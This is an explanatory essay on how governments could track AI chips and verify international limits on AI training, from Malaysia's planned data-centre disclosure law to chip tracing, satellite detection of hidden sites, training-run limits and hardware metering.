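Serial numbers can link a missing chip to a buyer, which a count can't do. In November 2026 the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte traced a rack of 72 Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre to a Malaysian customer, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte said it had shipped the rack legally in late 2025 as a sample, with export permits and a signed promise not to resell it to restricted destinations. Allied analysts copied serial numbers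 from German tanks to estimate how many existed. A single rack is little help in estimating a total, but it shows that at least one buyer's promise didn't keep chips out of China.

### Malaysia's disclosure plan

On 12 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced a plan to make data centres disclose their operators, locations and GPU imports, according to Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). They would also have to report their electricity use. Malaysiakini's *政府将立法监管数据中心，研究取缔管制晶片再出口* reports Johari as saying that some people had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips for it and then sent them abroad. Malaysia had approved 117 data-centre projects, of which 55 were operating.

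Electricity looks like a good check on such a scheme. Chips that have left the country use no power in Malaysia, and an electricity company keeps its own record because it wants to bill for what it supplies. The difficulty is in converting power to chips. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* gives ratings of 700 watts for an H100 or H200 and 1,000 watts for a B200. If 50 megawatts (MW) went entirely to chips running at those ratings, it would supply:

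| Chip | Rated power | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 watts | 71,400 | 71,400 |
| B200 | 1,000 watts | 50,000 | 114,000 |

A site full of B200s would have 30% fewer chips than a site full of H100s using the same amount of electricity, but about 60% more computing power. Dividing a site's power supply by the power each chip draws would overstate the number of chips in both cases, because cooling, networking and other processors need electricity too. If these used 40% of the supply, for illustration, 50 MW would run about 43,000 H100s or 30,000 B200s.

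Chips also use less than their rated power when their workload is lighter. If all of Megaspeed's chips were identical, 86,000 at full power would use as much electricity as 136,000 averaging 63% of full power, so an official with only a meter reading could not tell whether 50,000 chips were missing.

The meter is more useful for catching large mismatches. At 1,000 watts per chip, an operator that declared 50,000 B200s but used only 5 MW for months could be running at most a tenth of them at full power. The rest might be idle, waiting for installation or in another country. Officials couldn't tell which from the reading, but they would have a reason to visit. They couldn't detect the loss of one rack of 72 chips, which uses about 0.14% of a 50 MW supply.

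A smuggler could also keep electricity use up by running other equipment in place of the missing GPUs, much as someone stealing nuclear fuel might leave dummy assemblies behind. The plan makes this easier than necessary because operators would have to declare only GPUs subject to American export controls. Unrestricted GPUs would use electricity without appearing in the declared total, so they could stand in for restricted ones that had been removed.

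Another part of the plan would raise the cost of a sham data centre. Operators would pay for all the electricity capacity they reserve, even if they use only half of it. Johari said the aim was to stop companies from reserving power years before they need it, but the charge would also apply to anyone who reserved a large supply as cover for chips they intended to send elsewhere.

None of this is law yet. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* reports that the Digital Ministry expects to put a Digital Infrastructure (Data Centre) Bill before Parliament in 2027 if the government approves it. Until then, Malaysia relies mainly on its Strategic Trade Act and on permits, which it has required since July 2025 for exporting or transshipping advanced American AI chips, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb,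 Minister says* (2026). Malaysia therefore had no specific permit rule for these chips during the first 18 months of the two years in which the server gap arose. An exporter might still have falsified a declaration that American investigators could later obtain.

In late November the trade ministry also had no details from operators about their customers in China. Operators had never had to supply them, and many had signed confidentiality agreements. Some operators only rent out buildings and power, and may not know who uses the chips inside. Johari has asked Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers, which would let officials check the operators' declarations against a second record. He has not said whether operators will have to report models and serial numbers, or whether anyone will count the chips on site.

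## Compute as evidence in an international AI agreement

Malaysia's plan would have data centres declare their chips to one government, whereas an international agreement to limit AI development would ask governments to declare their chips to rivals, who would expect some governments to cheat. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests an agency that would check national rules much as the IAEA checks nuclear plants, with access to the best chips as the reward for joining. Other proposals would ban the largest training runs. Under either approach, inspectors would mainly check chips and the computations run on them.

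### Declared and undeclared computing

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split the problem in two. Inspectors have to confirm that a country uses its declared computing as it claims, and that it has no large undeclared computing. By "large" they mean thousands of high-end AI chips running for several months. Each half contains two tasks:

- Confirm that the declared work happened as described.
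- Confirm that this work obeyed the rules, for example that a model passed a required safety test.
- Confirm that known data centres did no other large job.
- Confirm that nobody is running a large set of AI chips in secret, either at a hidden site or in an unreported part of a known one.

A government that wants to cheat will pick the task that inspectors do worst, so the whole system is only about as good as its weakest part. A large country may not need a hidden data centre. If it declares a million H100s and inspectors can account for 95% of their computing, the remaining 5% is equivalent to 50,000 chips. At 40% of full speed, those chips would perform 1.5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, more than California's threshold. A government could also split a banned job evenly between a known site and a hidden one. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest setting the limit for each part lower than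 the limit for the total, perhaps at half.

Inspectors can't simply read a rival's code and copy its models, because a spy would want both. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors run their tests on computers that both governments have secured, and leave with little more than a pass or fail result.

### Tracing chips from the factory

The search for undeclared computing can start with supply records. Besides TSMC's factories, inspectors could watch SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, the only companies that make the fast memory AI chips need. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the items that nuclear exporters control, but only one to three for many steps in making AI chips. An agency could record each chip at the factory, follow it to a data centre and compare the totals:

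missing chips = chips made − chips scrapped − chips located

This works for any number of chips, but as with Megaspeed, some of the missing chips may have an innocent explanation, such as belonging to a small owner who appears in no record. The total also doesn't show where the missing chips are.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to show how much is publicly known today about who owns AI chips and where they are. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, or 78%, to the company that owned them. It had traced only 15% to specific buildings, though it was looking only for large sites. It attributed 1.1 million of the 4.5 million chips without an identified corporate owner to China, and the rest to a mix of small companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these, which would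 leave about a million missing.

An agency with access to company records should do better. Suppose that buyers worldwide have 20 million H100-equivalents and the agency traces 99% of them. The missing 1% is 200,000, and in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) they could perform:

200,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second × 40% × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 6 × 10^26 operations

This is six times a threshold of 10^26. It assumes that all the missing chips still work, that one organisation controls them and can make them work together, and that they run at 40% of their 16-bit speed, as Meta's did for its largest Llama 3.1 model. If a thousand owners had 200 chips each, none could exceed about 6 × 10^23 operations in that time. The larger figure is therefore the most that a secret project could do in 90 days, not an estimate of what anyone is doing. A project that ran for a year could do four times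 as much.

The same calculation in reverse shows how complete the agency's records would have to be.

| Limit on a training run | H100s that could reach it in 90 days | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 32,500 | 0.16% |
| 10^25 | 3,250 | 0.016% |
| 10^24 | 325 | 0.0016% |

To rule out a secret run of 10^26 operations from its records alone, the agency would have to trace all but about one chip in 600. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling into China, 660,000 H100-equivalents, is about twenty times the number the agency could leave untraced. Inspectors at a large plutonium plant have the same problem, since a small percentage error in their accounting amounts to more plutonium than a bomb needs.

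### Signs of a hidden data centre

If chips are missing, inspectors must look for the buildings that house them. Koopmanschap and Barten compare how sites of three sizes would look from outside. The last column again assumes 90 days at 40% of full speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | What else looks similar | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Factories, cryptocurrency mines | 3 × 10^25 |
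| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 3 × 10^24 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | Nearly half of American commercial buildings | 3 × 10^23 |

Grid records can reveal a data centre because it draws a large, steady supply of power day and night, while most commercial buildings' use rises and falls. A utility could easily find every 10 MW customer with this pattern, but the list would include smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with an average capacity of 75 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and most of the world's data centres are not used to train large AI models. A 0.1 MW site is one of millions of mid-sized commercial customers. Ansari found no published study of how often power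 monitoring misidentifies other work as AI training.

Grid records also depend on the honesty of whoever supplies them, which is a problem if the government itself is cheating. A government could also keep a site off the grid. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers.

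Cooling equipment is more revealing, at least at large sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling equipment normally found at a much bigger one. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. Smaller sites are harder to spot, because one a tenth as large uses the same kind of chiller as a hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

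Satellites can also detect the heat itself. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes infrared imaging as particularly promising for finding concealed data centres. The main difficulty is telling AI from other computing. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes an infrared image of a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, that shows features 3.5 metres across, but nothing about the heat distinguishes mining from AI.

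Satellites can observe a data centre's construction most easily before the roof goes on. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests using them to watch for undeclared construction, and checking the design of declared data centres for secret rooms that could hold extra chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes how its researchers estimate a site's capacity by comparing satellite images with building permits and hardware specifications. The owners announced most of these sites, as well as the two in FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, which are in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, Tennessee. Such work tests how well analysts can measure a known data centre, which is easier than finding a hidden one.

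The best published evidence on finding data centres in satellite images comes from a program that Joshua Clymer released in 2025. It found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten take 10 MW as the size above which satellites are reliable, and acknowledge that the figure depends on this one analysis. The true limit could be lower, because the sample had no data centres between 3.2 and 10 MW. A wide search also produces false alarms. If a program wrongly flagged 1% of a million industrial buildings, inspectors would have 10,000 sites to rule out.

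The 10 MW figure also assumes that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape notice if deliberately concealed, though the upper end would be difficult. Baker and colleagues regard satellite images and inspections as useful alongside other methods, but too easy to evade on their own.

Improving chips make the problem worse. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a Google data centre in Nebraska has about 199,000 H100-equivalents, almost exactly the missing 1% in the earlier example, and its computers use 237 MW. Epoch AI projects that by late 2028 it will have 904,000 H100-equivalents using 395 MW. A 10 MW site would hold about 8,400 H100-equivalents at the current ratio and about 23,000 at the 2028 ratio. Even if satellites can still find every site of 10 MW or more in 2028, a site just below that size could therefore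 hold nearly three times as much computing power as it could now.

People who work on a secret project can report it whatever its buildings look like. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These counts exclude most of the people who build and maintain data centres. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%, compared with 18% for 20 people. The real chances could be much lower, because a government would choose loyal staff and watch them closely. AI systems that do more of the engineering would also reduce the number of people involved. Reports can be mistaken or malicious, and inspectors would still need to visit the site. But a whistleblower programme needs no new technology, and it can reveal other kinds of cheating, such as tampering with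 a meter.

### Limits on clusters and limits on training runs

An agreement could limit how many chips anyone connects together, or how many operations anyone uses to train a model. Koopmanschap and Barten compiled the limits from four 2025 proposals. One of them, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop training above a set total of compute. The others are a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

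| Proposal | Banned training run | Licensed or monitored training run | Banned cluster | Licensed or monitored cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | – | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | – | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 per second (10,000 H100s) | 10^17 per second (100 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 per second (100,000 H100s) | 10^18 per second (1,000 H100s) |

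Inspectors could check a cluster limit by counting chips, as with the cluster trigger in the revoked American order. Such a limit can make a training limit almost redundant. The largest cluster allowed under Miotti and colleagues' proposal would take about eight years at 40% of full speed to reach the banned total of 10^27. The largest allowed under Aguirre's would take nine and a half months, so the training limit would still matter.

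The drawback is that a cluster limit also restricts companies that only run existing models for customers. If a whole site counts as one cluster, Google's data centre in Omaha is already at twice Aguirre's limit and twenty times that of Miotti and colleagues. Exempting chips that only run models would bring back the problem of telling training from inference.

A training limit leaves large data centres free to serve customers, but a low limit is hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10^24 operations, which a thousand H100s could perform in 29 days at a site that looks like a supermarket from above. This is presumably why their draft would monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s. Sixteen chips would need five years to reach the limit, which leaves a wide margin, but the agency would have to track a very large number of owners.

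### What is ready and what is not

Inspectors enforcing a limit on AI training need to know what the chips have been used for. Ansari rates cloud companies' billing records as usable evidence today, though they don't show when one customer rents from several companies. Software can also recognise AI training from a cluster's power use and network traffic. It was 95% accurate across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against users who disguise their work.

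Inspectors could also repeat part of a declared training run. The developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals, and inspectors choose some intervals at random, rerun them on a computer they trust and compare the results. If the developer had invented 5% of the intervals, rerunning 60 would include at least one false one about 95% of the time. Inspectors would still have to recognise it as false. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to construct convincing fakes, and the tests for detecting them need more research.

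Rerunning declared work cannot detect work that the developer left out. To detect it, Baker and colleagues suggest attaching power meters to the chips, or devices that copy a sample of the data passing between them. If the declared jobs account for only 80% of the electricity used, the chips have probably done other work too. Engineers could add simple meters to existing data centres, but accurate results might require one for every chip, which could mean millions of meters. With only one meter per rack, a larger undeclared job could go undetected within the measurement error. The devices that copy data are further from being ready, because the most thorough versions would require manufacturers to redesign the equipment that connects the chips.

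Chips that securely count their own operations are the least ready. The H100 already has counters for operations and power use, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and whoever controls the chip's software can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop a tamper-resistant version, which would then take another 4 years to become widespread. Replacing older chips sooner would be expensive. Baker and colleagues put the cost of 4 million new H100s at $120 billion.

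Experts disagree about whether such chips would be secure enough for rival governments to rely on. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives estimates of what it would take to make them that secure, ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". The record so far supports the pessimists. Baker and colleagues report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's chip-security features in 2024.

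As a last resort, inspectors could watch a government switch its chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable even when every other method fails. But it would end all permitted uses of those chips, so few governments would agree to it unless they were very frightened.

### Is time running out for such limits?

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development before they decide to use it. The reason is that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it. Until someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, governments can concentrate on large sites. After that, governments would also have to watch every small cluster that could run a copy.

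Deleting the model would not solve this. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and developers save many copies during training. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that the last copy is gone. Barnett therefore considers creating such a model almost impossible to reverse, whereas a government that refuses inspections today could still change its mind.

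Better algorithms could bring that moment closer and make it harder to predict. A training run of 10^26 operations takes 32,500 H100s about 90 days. If the compute needed for the same capability fell by 3× a year, the low end of the range Barnett cites, then after just over three years 1,000 H100s could reach that capability in the same time. At 60× a year, the high end, it would take about ten months. Enforcing an agreement would then require finding sites that satellites probably can't detect. Both periods are shorter than the five and a half to eight years that secure metering chips might need.

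Small sites may also come to matter because of distributed training, in which chips at different places work on the same model. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that large companies have already trained models across several data centres, and that start-ups have trained much smaller ones over ordinary internet connections. The start-ups' models performed worse than others of similar size. Spreading the work out doesn't reduce the total compute required, so Kryś and colleagues expect the companies with the most chips to stay ahead and export controls to remain useful. But distributed training weakens any rule based only on the size of each site. Chip records and whistleblowers would still work, because neither depends on finding one large building.

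Barnett accepts that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or which model will be the first that is too dangerous to contain. He concludes that governments should act early, which is reasonable if the early steps are cheap, as he says they are. But without knowing these thresholds, nobody can test his claims that there is still time and that it is running out.

Koopmanschap and Barten's results are the best evidence that some measures may keep working for longer. They agree that finding hidden sites becomes impractical as the relevant size shrinks, but they find no size at which tracking new chips stops working. An agency that recorded every chip from the factory onwards would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. The hidden stock would then stop growing and gradually wear out. Barnett himself thinks that tracking new chips is considerably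 easier than finding those already sold.

This answers only part of his argument. A fixed stock of hidden chips becomes more useful as algorithms improve, and chip records can't recover a model that someone has already copied. Barnett's plan therefore includes restrictions on research into more efficient training, which would be much harder to verify than a count of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten also assume that governments carry out the tracking properly. They don't discuss how the United States and China would check each other's work, or whether either would let inspectors into a military data centre.

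Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could permanently stop a particular capability from spreading, because chips and algorithms will keep improving. But verification could give governments time to understand the newest models and prepare defences before others can build the same thing. A limit that fails after five years might still be worth having for that purpose. Belfield's projections support this view. He expects that the largest training runs could use tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts of power by 2030. Projects of that size would be far too large to hide, even while older capabilities spread to sites that inspectors can't find.

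On any of these views, it makes sense to start recording new chips at the factory soon, because every year without records adds to the chips an agency would later have to find.
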